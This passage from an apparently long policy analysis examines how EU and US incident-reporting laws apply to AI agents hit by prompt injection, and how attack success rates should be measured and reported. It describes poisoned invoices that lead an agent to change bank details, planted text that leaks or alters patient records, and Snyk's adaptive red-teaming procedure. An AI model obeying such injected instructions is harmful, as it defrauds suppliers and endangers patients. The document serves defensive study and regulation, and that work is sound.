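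*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes compulsory reports whether or not harm has occurred. Before publicly releasing a frontier system, developers would write a "national security case" setting out claims about its safety. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment and obtain the information it needed to investigate the cause.

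The idea would also work quite well for smaller systems. If the maker of an invoice agent claimed that no email could change a supplier's bank details without a clerk's approval, a single test that bypassed that approval would be reportable, even if no money moved. The scheme shares a weakness with the proposal to measure flaws against a model card, because a developer who claims little has little to report under either. But a government agency could reject a vague safety case, while a model card needs no one's approval.

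Regulators could easily receive too many near-miss reports. The three US agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If this definition were extended to prompt injection, which it leaves out, it might cover every poisoned email that reaches an agent. If 1,000 such emails arrive and the agent obeys 3% of them, it proposes a forbidden change in 30 cases, from which a regulator can learn a good deal. The other 970, in which the agent did nothing wrong, are closer to ordinary spam. A rule could keep the useful cases by counting a near miss only when the agent took or proposed a forbidden action and something else stopped it.

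The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, took a more cautious position at a workshop in May 2026. In its slides, available as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it distinguished information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and is meant for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that a qualifying incident has occurred, usually given by industry within a fixed period. The Forum runs a channel for sharing information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, but takes no part in mandatory reporting.

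The Forum recommends defining incident reporting precisely, and warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against information-sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger a duty to report. Its members are among the companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in keeping the duty narrow. Its warning about information sharing is still sound, because if telling a competitor about a near miss started a two-day legal deadline, a company's lawyers would advise it to say nothing. Its objection to short deadlines is weaker, at least in the EU, where a provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report.

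Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that reporting rules should be tied to the public purposes they serve. For AI agents, that would favour two sets of rules. When a company has caused serious harm, the purpose is accountability, so it should have to name itself, preserve the evidence and answer questions. For near misses the purpose is learning, so a regulator could ask for less, perhaps a quarterly count with a few examples, and promise not to fine companies based on these reports. The EU's code of practice goes part of the way by including near misses in reports on serious incidents, but authorities therefore see them only after harm has occurred.

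It is less clear who should file such reports. NIST's report on the May workshop, IR 8621, draws on the views of more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the report as covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so its scope includes the poisoned invoice, which the October definition leaves out. The report leaves to future work how incident information should be shared and how responsibilities should be divided among developers, deployers and users. Dividing responsibilities is especially awkward for near misses. The clerk who refuses a forged change works for the deployer and may see the refusal as an ordinary part of the job. The model's provider could use a hundred such refusals to retrain the model, but it sees none of them unless the deployer passes them on.

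## Reporting duties already in force for payments and personal records

Some deployers must already report certain incidents to a regulator. A bank in the EU must report a major attack on its computer systems within a day, and a clinic must report a leak of patient data within three days. Neither duty depends on whether AI was involved. On one view, this is right because these older rules already cover most of the harm that agents can do.

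There are good reasons for this view. The rules apply when money or data has gone to the wrong place, whether a clerk, a thief or an agent sent it. Most of them bind the organisation that ran the agent, which holds the logs and usually receives complaints first. They are also in force now, while the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents will have little effect before December 2027.

Five laws matter most. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. HIPAA covers health information in the United States. NIS2 is an EU cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. Unlike the other four, the Cyber Resilience Act binds the manufacturers of hardware and software, not the organisations that use these products.

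| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firm, to its supervisor | A "major" incident in its computer systems | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; second report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month after the second |
| GDPR | Organisation in charge of the data, to the data protection authority | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware |
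| HIPAA | Healthcare provider or insurer, to patients and the US health department | Forbidden access to, use of or disclosure of health information, unless compromise is improbable | Patients: 60 days after discovery. Department: the same for 500 people or more, otherwise 60 days after the year ends |
| NIS2 | Organisation in a covered sector, to the national cybersecurity authority or response team | Significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, and a month after that for a final report |
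| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer, to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a remedy exists (vulnerability) or a month after the 72-hour notification (incident) |

### When the agent pays a fraudster

Suppose a furniture maker's agent redirects an €80,000 payment. DORA does not apply to the company because it is not a financial firm. Its bank is one, but the bank carried out a valid order on working systems, so it has no obvious incident of its own to report. NIS2 doesn't cover furniture makers either. Even for cloud providers and similar businesses, the rules in Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* set the financial threshold at €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so this theft would usually fall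 below it.

The GDPR might apply, depending on the supplier. A self-employed carpenter's bank details are personal data, so changing them without authority is a breach, but a limited company's bank details generally aren't personal data. Whether any regulator hears about the agent would therefore depend on the unpaid supplier's legal form, which is unrelated to the flaw.

The result is different if an insurer uses the same kind of agent to pay garages for repairing customers' cars. DORA covers insurers, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the test for a major incident. The incident must affect a critical service, which includes any financial service that requires authorisation, and must meet at least two of several thresholds. Paying claims probably counts as a critical service, though paying the insurer's own stationery bill may not.

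One of these thresholds is a cost of more than €100,000, according to DORA Docs' *Incident classification*. The insurer must count the stolen money, extra staff time, legal advice and forensic work, and may not subtract anything it recovers. If the investigation costs €25,000, the total is €105,000 even if the bank gets all €80,000 of the stolen money back. Another threshold is met when the incident lasts more than 24 hours from start to resolution, as it would if nobody noticed a changed bank account for three weeks.

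So the insurer must report the theft. If it discovers the theft at nine on Monday morning, it should send its supervisor a first notification by nine on Tuesday morning, under the time limits in Springlex's *Article 5 Time limits for the initial notification* (2025).

An incident also counts as major and must be reported, whatever it costs, if someone has gained malicious, unauthorised access to the systems behind a critical service and data losses may follow. "Data losses" include unauthorised changes that make data inaccurate. It is unclear whether the attacker here gained access, because the attacker only sent an email and the agent, which was allowed to edit the record, made the change. An insurer that would prefer not to report a small theft can argue that nobody broke in, but a supervisor could answer that being able to dictate changes to a record amounts to having access.

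DORA also has a rule that suits erratic agents rather well. Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together pass the test. Two thefts of €60,000 each could therefore require a report when neither would alone. Most firms must check for such patterns every month. However, the rule works only if somebody has recognised the agent's behaviour as the common cause. An insurer that blames the first theft on a careless clerk and the second on a weak email filter will not count them together.

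### When the clinic's agent leaks or alters records

A clinic's agent reads referral letters, updates patients' records and answers requests for copies of them. In one case, text planted in a letter makes the agent send 40 patients' files to a stranger. In another, the agent deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's record.

Under the GDPR, a breach can be an unauthorised or accidental disclosure or alteration of personal data, so the clinic doesn't have to find out whether there was an attacker. An agent can cause a breach by confusing two patients with the same surname or by obeying a planted instruction.

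The clinic has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority. It doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but that would be hard to argue when the breach involves a missing allergy. If the risk is high, the clinic must also tell the patients directly and without undue delay, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

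The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify the authority. This is normally the clinic. The agent's vendor is normally a processor, which handles data on the clinic's behalf and must tell the clinic about a breach. Agents can blur these roles. Iglesias (2026), in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, summarises advice from Spain's data protection authority that the roles need specific analysis when an agent uses outside services or is itself another company's service. If the agent sends letters to an online translation tool, the clinic should decide in advance who is responsible for that tool, because 72 hours is a short time to work that out.

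An American clinic has much longer to report. If it discovers on 10 January 2026 that 40 patient files have leaked, HIPAA requires it to tell the patients by 11 March. Because the leak affects fewer than 500 people, the clinic has until 1 March 2027 to notify the Department of Health and Human Services, and by then the AI provider may have replaced the model several times.

HIPAA may not require any notice of the deleted allergy. Its breach rule covers the acquisition, access, use and disclosure of health information. Unauthorised modification falls under the definition of a "security incident", which a clinic must deal with and document internally. The duty to report is therefore weaker for the deletion than for a disclosure, although the deletion is more likely to kill a patient. A lawyer could argue that the deletion was also a forbidden use, which the breach rule does cover.

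The European rules may soon become less demanding. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that organizations notify the authority only of breaches likely to create a high risk, and that they have 96 hours to do so (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks can't begin until Parliament has a position too. For now the limit remains 72 hours. The proposal would probably not affect either of the clinic's two breaches. It would end the duty to report smaller ones, such as an agent sending one patient's appointment time to another, even though a run of small mistakes may be the first sign that an agent has become less reliable.

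### The overlap rule in Article 73

The EU AI Act accepts some of these older duties in place of its own. Under Article 73(9), providers of listed high-risk systems who already have equivalent reporting duties need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of such devices.

The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* applies Article 73(9) to financial firms that provide systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. If a bank's own scoring system fails and rejects every applicant for a day, the bank would at most have to report under DORA. But if the system shuts out a minority by rejecting people because of their postcode, the bank must report under the AI Act as well.

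The exemption depends on who the provider is. A software company that sells the same scoring system to banks is usually not a financial firm, so it has no duty to report under DORA and keeps its full duty under the AI Act. The authority that supervises AI could therefore learn of a serious failure in the purchased system but not of an identical failure in one that a bank built for itself.

For the clinic, paragraph 10 matters only if the agent counts as a medical device. An agent that files letters probably doesn't, but one that recommends doses may. If it does, its manufacturer would report harmful malfunctions under medical device law. That law is broader than the AI Act in one respect, because its definition of an incident includes user errors caused by a device's ergonomic features, while the draft guidance on the AI Act excludes harm from users' unexpected errors.

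The Commission has left the overlap with the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act for later guidance. Makers of AI systems in lifts, toys and machinery may have to report the same incident twice. This would be tedious for them, but it would give the AI authority its own report. Where the overlap rule applies, the authority has to rely on a report written on another regulator's form.

### No field for the model

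The EU's official forms have no dedicated field for the model, its version, the text that misled it or the attack success rate. The DORA form, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025), has 76 fields. The GDPR form is a draft, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026). The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the fields for the Cyber Resilience Act in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The table shows where each piece of information fits best.

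| Information | DORA form | Draft GDPR form | Cyber Resilience Act form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Affected infrastructure components | Free text on systems and software | "Product" |
| Injected text | Techniques used; indicators of compromise | Optional attachment: copy of a phishing message | "General nature of the exploit" |
| Attack success rate | Nothing close; the percentage of affected transactions is a different measure | Nothing close | Nothing close |

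The percentage of affected transactions could easily mislead. Suppose an insurer makes 2,000 payments a day, and an attacker sends it 100 poisoned invoices, three of which succeed. The affected transactions are 0.15% of a day's payments, but the attack success rate is 3%. The first figure measures the damage this attacker did, while the second gives some idea of what the next attacker could do by sending more invoices.

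A firm can describe the whole incident in the free-text fields, but one in a hurry may write only "unauthorised payment following a change of bank details". That would equally describe a stolen password, a dishonest clerk or a forged letter, so the supervisor might reasonably recommend the wrong fix, such as stronger passwords. If three insurers that use the same model submit that description in the same month, nobody can see what the incidents have in common or warn a fourth insurer. The provider can't test whether its next version resists the attack, because no one has kept the email. Without a count of the poisoned invoices the agent received, nobody can tell how often the attack succeeds.

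The DORA form has a field for whether the incident came from a third-party provider, which might lead a supervisor to the company that supplies the model. But an insurer could honestly answer no, because from its point of view the rented model was available all day and responded normally.

On the GDPR form, the clinic must choose from 25 descriptions of the incident, none of which mentions AI. The clinic could file the deleted allergy under "Phishing / social engineering", "Misconfiguration", "Technical malfunction" or "Unauthorised data modification", so an authority that tried to count such cases would miss many of them. In *Contribution to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Template*, Tfeyl (2026), a Paris lawyer, proposes adding "Unauthorised access via prompt injection" and two other AI options, as well as a field to show whether the breach is a serious incident under Article 73. Her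 options would make cases easier to find but wouldn't identify the model. The prompt injection option also fits the leaked files better than the deleted allergy, because an allergy can be deleted without any outsider seeing the data.

Industry is likely to resist longer forms. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objects that the draft's 126 fields go far beyond the four kinds of information the GDPR explicitly requires. This complaint is fair for the form as a whole, but less so for a few questions on AI. The draft already hides many fields until an earlier answer makes them relevant. A yes-or-no question about whether an AI system was involved would take most organisations a few seconds, and only those that answered yes would see the rest. There may still be time to add the question. According to the EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026), the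 consultation closed on 5 August 2026, and the board had yet to decide when authorities would start using the form.

EU institutions are putting more effort into where companies send their reports. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposed single entry point for incidents that companies must now report separately under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and other laws. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states would prefer one entry point in each country. Either would save work and might help authorities notice that two reports concern the same event, but neither would help them link separate events to the same model unless the reports named it.

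### Whether a model flaw is an "exploitable vulnerability"

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer than the other four laws to requiring a report about the flaw itself. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*) and extend to products already on the market, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product, regardless of the size of any loss, once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission.

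The Act could fill the gap in the furniture maker's case. If the company had bought its agent as installable software and told the vendor about the theft, the vendor might have 24 hours to send a warning. The Act would not cover an agent the company had built for its own use, or most agents that customers reach only through a website. For other agents, much depends on whether a tendency to obey strangers' emails legally counts as a vulnerability.

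The Act's wording favours a broad reading of "vulnerability". It defines the term as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, which doesn't require a faulty line of code. An *exploitable* vulnerability is one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". An attack that works 3% of the time seems to meet that condition, since an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. Article 15 of the AI Act already uses the word in this broad sense. Its list of attacks that exploit "AI specific vulnerabilities" includes inputs designed to make a model err.

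The Act's wording also supports arguments that the duty does not cover a flaw in the model. ComplexDiscovery (2026) points out that the duty concerns a vulnerability "contained in" the manufacturer's product. Many vendors rent their model from another company, and the Act treats remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed the software that does it or took responsibility for that design. A rented model may therefore be outside the product. Even when the weights come with the product, a vendor could argue that they are not software, because the Act defines software as computer code and the weights are a file of learned numbers.

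A more serious objection to a broad reading is that it would ban the sale of any agent that reads text from strangers, which legislators can hardly have intended. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and a broad reading would count every language model's general susceptibility to injected instructions as one.

But this objection only shows that the general tendency is not enough. Whether an adversary can use a weakness effectively depends on the conditions in which the product operates. An agent that can't change bank details until a clerk has phoned the supplier is not exploitable for this theft in any practical sense, but an agent with the same model and no such check is. On that reading, the vendor of the unchecked agent must report, wherever the model runs, because its own product lacks the check. The model's provider would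 usually have nothing to report, even if its model made the attack unusually easy.

A vendor that is unsure whether it has a vulnerability should also consider the duty to report severe incidents. These are events that harm, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, which fairly describes what the poisoned email did to the supplier's record. Which duty the vendor reports under affects what the authorities learn. According to ENISA, the final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, so a vendor that never finds one may never owe that report. The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification, whether or not there is a remedy, and must include the likely threat or root cause.

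ENISA also plans to let anyone voluntarily report vulnerabilities, threats, incidents and near misses through the same platform. The clerk who refuses a forged change of bank details could then report it officially, but the form still has no field for the AI model involved.

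## The case for measuring attack success in each deployment

None of the official reporting forms has a field for how often an attack on an agent succeeds. Supporters of the fifth view, that each deployment needs its own measurements, think that success rate is the most useful thing to record.

A model-level flaw shows up in only some runs, so an attack success rate describes it better than a yes or no. Because the system prompt, tools and filters all affect the rate, it applies only to the deployment tested.

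Hofer, Fischer and Baader (2026), writing for the security company Snyk, argue in *How We Evaluate Model Risk* for measuring attack success rates. A model accepts a practically unlimited range of inputs and responds with some randomness, so nobody can prove that it will never make a dangerous tool call, but testers can measure how much effort an attacker needs to cause one. Hofer and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where "more secure" roughly means that the best known attack takes more computing power.

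Tests at OpenAI show how much a failure rate can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and safety, includes trials in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions could lead models to make mistakes. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a 38.0% rate of unauthorised transactions. The rate fell to 7.4% when the testers added a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. These trials mostly tested carelessness rather than resistance to an attacker, but a record with one figure for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have been badly wrong for one of the two set-ups.

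### What a rate has to state

An attack success rate is successes divided by attempts, but both terms need a definition. VentureBeat (2026), comparing four developers' disclosures, explains that Anthropic counts in two ways. A per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and a per-scenario rate is the share of test environments in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester sends ten poisoned emails to each of 100 differently arranged copies of the invoice agent, and in 12 of the copies exactly one email works. The per-attempt rate is 1.2% and the per-scenario rate is 12%.

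A reader needs at least six details to interpret either figure:

| Detail | What a test of the invoice agent might state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A program that rewrites each email after it fails | A test with old, familiar prompts looks as demanding as one with an expert attacker |
| Number of tries | Ten emails for each of 100 copies | Readers confuse 1.2% per email with 12% per copy |
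| Goal | Change a supplier's bank details | A rude reply counts the same as a theft |
| Surface | Invoices arriving through the mailbox connector | A company applies a rate for web pages to email |
| Safeguards | Email filter on, clerk's confirmation off | A buyer assumes protection it doesn't have |
| How testers judged success | The bank details in the test database had changed | An agent that only announced the change counts as having made it |

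Public records can hold much of this. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2026) has a report on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, hosted by Together AI. An automated scanner tried one kind of injection 256 times, and the model resisted 253 times. The report names the model, host, scanner and exact test, so others could repeat it. Its number, AVID-2026-R0359, suggests that automated scans have made the database much larger than the ten reports found in an earlier count. However, the attack only tried to make the model output a planted string, so the result is weak evidence of whether an agent would move money.

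### The arithmetic for the invoice agent

Suppose the company puts a filter in front of its invoice agent and then tests the agent with 1,000 poisoned emails. Twelve of them get the agent to change a supplier's bank details, so the attack success rate is 1.2%. Another 1,000 emails would probably give a slightly different rate, so the company should also report a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

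The Wilson interval is a good choice when successes are rare. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.012 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%. AVID's three failures in 256 attempts also come to 1.2%, but the smaller test gives an interval of 0.4% to 3.4%. This is why a record should contain the counts as well as the percentage.

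An attacker can send more than one email. If each try has an independent 1.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.988^50, or about 45%. Across the Wilson interval for the 1.2% rate, that chance ranges from 29% to 65%.

Even if none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be close to 1%, because an agent with a rate of exactly 1% would resist all 300 independent attempts about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate consistent with a test in which no attack succeeds is three divided by the number of attempts. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

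### When some attacks always work

The 45% figure is based on the assumption that every email has the same small chance of working. But if the company's 1,000 emails were 250 wordings, each sent four times, and three wordings worked every time while the other 247 never did, there would still be 12 successes, a rate of 1.2%.

An attacker who picks one of these wordings at random and sends it 50 times now has only a 1.2% chance of success, because repeating a wording gives the same result. Sending 50 different wordings raises the chance to 49%, and an attacker who already knows a working wording will succeed every time. The interval is also wrong, because the company has effectively tested 250 wordings, not 1,000 independent emails. Three successes in 250 give a range of 0.4% to 3.5%.

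Real results fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and come close to 100% long before the 200th. Instead, all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of cases.

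So testers should measure the effect of repeated tries directly, not calculate it from a single-try rate. They should also report in which scenarios attacks succeeded. If all the successes come from three wordings, the company may be able to block those three. If they are spread over hundreds, the company should limit what the agent can do.

### From a rate to a sum of money

The company can turn a rate into an expected loss by multiplying it by two other numbers:

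expected loss = exposure × attack success rate × amount at risk

Exposure is the number of attacks that reach the agent in a given period, not the number of invoices it handles. If 200 poisoned emails arrive in a year, 1.2% of them succeed, and each success costs €20,000, the expected loss is €48,000. The Wilson interval for the success rate alone puts the expected loss between €28,000 and €83,000.

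This helps the company decide how much to spend on protection. If phoning suppliers cost €10,000 a year and stopped nine thefts in ten, it would save about €43,000. With two poisoned emails a year instead of 200, the calls would cost far more than they saved.

Exposure is usually the hardest of the three numbers to find, because the company doesn't notice every attack. Multiplying by an average rate also assumes that real attackers choose their emails much as the testers did. Criminals who discover that one wording works will keep using it, so both the exposure and the rate may jump after the first theft. The average also doesn't show how much the company could lose in a bad year. A company that could not survive a single €5 million mistake should lower its payment limit even if the expected loss is small.

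### Why one tool call is too little to grade

These calculations depend on testers counting successes correctly. Hofer and colleagues object to tests that grade only the next tool call an agent would make. Their example is b3, a benchmark that presents models with snapshots of attacks from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a red-teaming challenge by the security company Lakera. Suppose the invoice agent reads a poisoned invoice, looks up the supplier's record, and three calls later replaces the bank details. The agent would pass a single-call test because the lookup is harmless. Such a test would also miss an agent that did the damage in an unexpected way, perhaps by creating a second supplier with the attacker's account.

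Snyk's own method lets the agent finish its task in a simulated workplace:

1. Testers leave placeholders where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as a line on a bill.
2. When the agent opens the bill, an attacking model fills the placeholder with an injected instruction.
3. A second model judges how far the agent complied and gives the attacker feedback.
4. The software rewinds the agent and its surroundings to the moment before the injection, and the attacker tries an improved version.
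5. After a success, or when the attacker's computing budget runs out, the agent runs to the end with the best injection found.
6. Where possible, a program then checks what actually happened, for instance whether a stolen password reached the attacker's server.

For the invoice agent, the last step would compare the bank details in the test database before and after the run. A Snyk rate of 10% therefore means that the attacker succeeded on one task in ten, using up to the full budget on each, not that one email in ten works.

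Snyk converts the rates into risk scores from 0 to 1,000. For each attacker's goal, the score is 1,000 × min(2.5 × rate, 1) × impact/9, rounded up, with impact rated from 0 to 9. The factor of 2.5 means that any rate above 40% counts as certain success, on the reasoning that an attacker who can retry needs only one success. The company would learn more from seeing the rate and impact separately, because very different risks can get similar scores. An attack with the highest impact that works 4% of the time scores 100, while a nearly harmless attack with an impact of 1 that works every time scores 112.

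Snyk sells security tools, so it benefits if buyers lose confidence in developers' own tests. But its criticism of single-call grading is sound, and anyone can check it by letting an agent run for a few more steps. Single-call tests take little compute, so they are still useful for comparing many models, but passing one is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Snyk does not yet report the uncertainty in its own scores. In August 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 Terra 83 points and GPT-5.5 92, but that difference might disappear in a second run.

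### What the laboratories publish

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives the model a score of 0.963 for resisting prompt injection through connectors, down from 0.998 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking (higher is better). OpenAI already knew the attacks it tested, and its table doesn't give the number of attempts. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, which makes the same change look much more alarming. Mowshowitz argued in a review, *GPT 5.5*, that 99.8% was far too high for a realistic test and that OpenAI had not described exactly what it measured.

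In the card for its next series, GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed GPT-5.5's score on connectors as 1.000, up from 0.963 in April. It explained that figures for older models come from their latest versions, and that datasets and graders also change. A customer who had copied the April score into an inventory would have had an outdated figure within months and no way to tell whether the model had improved or the test had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 1.000 on connectors, but only 0.910 on a harder test of search and function calling. By September OpenAI had dropped both tests because recent models did so well on them that the results no longer distinguished between them.

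OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, averaged over individual queries, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan separately tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, using 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first result implies about one failure in 480 queries, while the second implies that an attacker who makes 15 attempts would succeed in about one scenario in 12. Both can be right because the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

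Anthropic has published success rates for adaptive attackers, who change their approach based on the model's responses. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. VentureBeat warns that these safeguards come with Anthropic's own products, not with API access to the model. A company that builds its own agent on the API should therefore not rely on the 0.5% figure.

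Anthropic's later system cards are also hard to compare with one another. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, concludes from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. It criticises Anthropic for giving such declines little prominence under a reassuring headline, and finds a similar pattern at OpenAI. The two conclusions may rest on different tests in the card. Anthropic also measured an improvement in Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September card, notes better resistance to indirect injection. The November card for version 5.2 again has a section on the subject, according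 to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Google has previously published absolute attack success rates. SecurityWeek reported that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is, so its researchers make theirs as strong as possible. But for Gemini 3, VentureBeat found only a claim of increased resistance, without a number. Meta's figures concern its LlamaFirewall safeguards, which cut attack success on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%.

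| System tested | Published figure | Better if | Attacks | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, connectors | 0.963 at launch | Higher | Already known to OpenAI | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's test | 99.79% | Higher | Automated attacker | Query |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's test | 8.5% | Lower | 1,810 selected attacks | Scenario, within 15 tries |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards | Lower | Adaptive | Attempt |
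| Gemini 2.5, email | 53.6% | Lower | One adaptive method | Not stated |
| Meta's LlamaFirewall | 1.75% | Lower | Public benchmark | Not stated |

This table can't be used to rank the models because their tests differed. Subtracting GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 from 1 makes it look far safer than Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but GPT-5.5 faced familiar attacks, while Opus 4.8 faced attackers who adapted. VentureBeat regards Anthropic's high figure as a strength because Anthropic used a demanding test and published the result anyway. A buyer who chose the lowest number would reward the developer with the easiest test.

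### Cost, gaming, secrecy and false precision

Testing every deployment is expensive. The invoice company would need about 3,900 attempts with a new filter and another 3,900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the filter had halved an attack success rate of 1.2%. It would also need a copy of its system with a dummy bank, and someone who can run an adaptive attacker. A small firm may reasonably decide to spend the money on phoning suppliers instead.

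Vendors and customers can share much of this work. The vendor of an invoice agent can test the default configuration once for all its customers, and each customer can then test only what it has changed. Where a firm limit makes the theft impossible, a few checks that the limit works may be enough. VentureBeat still advises buyers to run their own tests and set a pass mark before an agent goes into use, because a vendor tests with its own prompts and permissions.

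Vendors can also make an attack success rate look better by choosing weak attacks, training the model on the test, or publishing results only for the surface where the model does best. One defence is to keep some of the test material out of training. Anthropic's browser tests used environments that it had kept out of training, and in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied training data. Outside testers are a stronger defence, especially if several developers face the same attacks with the same number of tries. Vendors could still choose which results to headline, so a buyer should ask for the full set.

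Publishing the results might help attackers. They could pick targets from a list of companies whose invoice agents fail 3% of the time, and they could reuse the text of a working email. This risk justifies withholding some of the results, but not all of them. A vendor can publish the test conditions and the attack success rate for its standard configuration while sharing the working emails only with people who can use them to fix or retest the agent. A company that runs a private agent could show its own rate only to its insurer or regulator. Secrecy offers less protection for widely sold agents, because criminals can buy one and test it themselves.

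The most serious problem is false precision. The interval of 0.7% to 2.1% covers only random variation in one test, and doesn't account for a more skilled attacker or a later change to the model. Hofer and colleagues therefore call any such score a lower bound on risk, meaning that it measures what one attacker achieved within one budget. Small differences within a single test can also mislead. In OpenAI's workplace trials, Astra's rate for leaking data was 4.3% without the confirmation policy and 4.5% with it. Without the number of runs, a reader can't tell whether the policy made leaks slightly more likely or had no effect.

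A lower bound is useful when it is high. If testers with a modest budget can redirect 3% of payments, the agent needs a stronger control, whatever a better attacker might achieve. A low rate supports a much weaker conclusion. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that human approval remain mandatory for payments even though the models have improved. Running 300 test emails without a successful attack would not justify removing that approval at the invoice company.

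## Does the flaw belong to the model or to the deployment?

Suppose a test shows that the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details in response to 3% of poisoned emails. The company still has to decide whether the fault lies in the model or in its own deployment. If it blames the model, it should warn other companies that use it, and it may want to switch models. If it blames its deployment, it should change the agent's tools or safeguards, and it has little to tell others. The five views differ mainly on this point. People who want separate records for models attribute the flaw to the model, while NVIDIA attributes it to the application. Supporters of testing each deployment doubt that a model has an attack success rate independent of its deployment.

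If the flaw is in the model, an attack that works against one vendor's agent, such as a poisoned invoice, should also work against other agents built on the same model, and should stop working when a vendor changes models. If the flaw is in the deployment, attack success rates should change when the vendor changes the agent's tools or safeguards but keeps the same model. Both predictions can be true of one agent, so the size of each effect matters.

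### One model on several surfaces

Anthropic tests its models on several surfaces, with and without safeguards. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic repeats the 31.5% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser and adds figures for other models and surfaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without safeguards and then with them, for models using extended thinking:

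| Model and date of card | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
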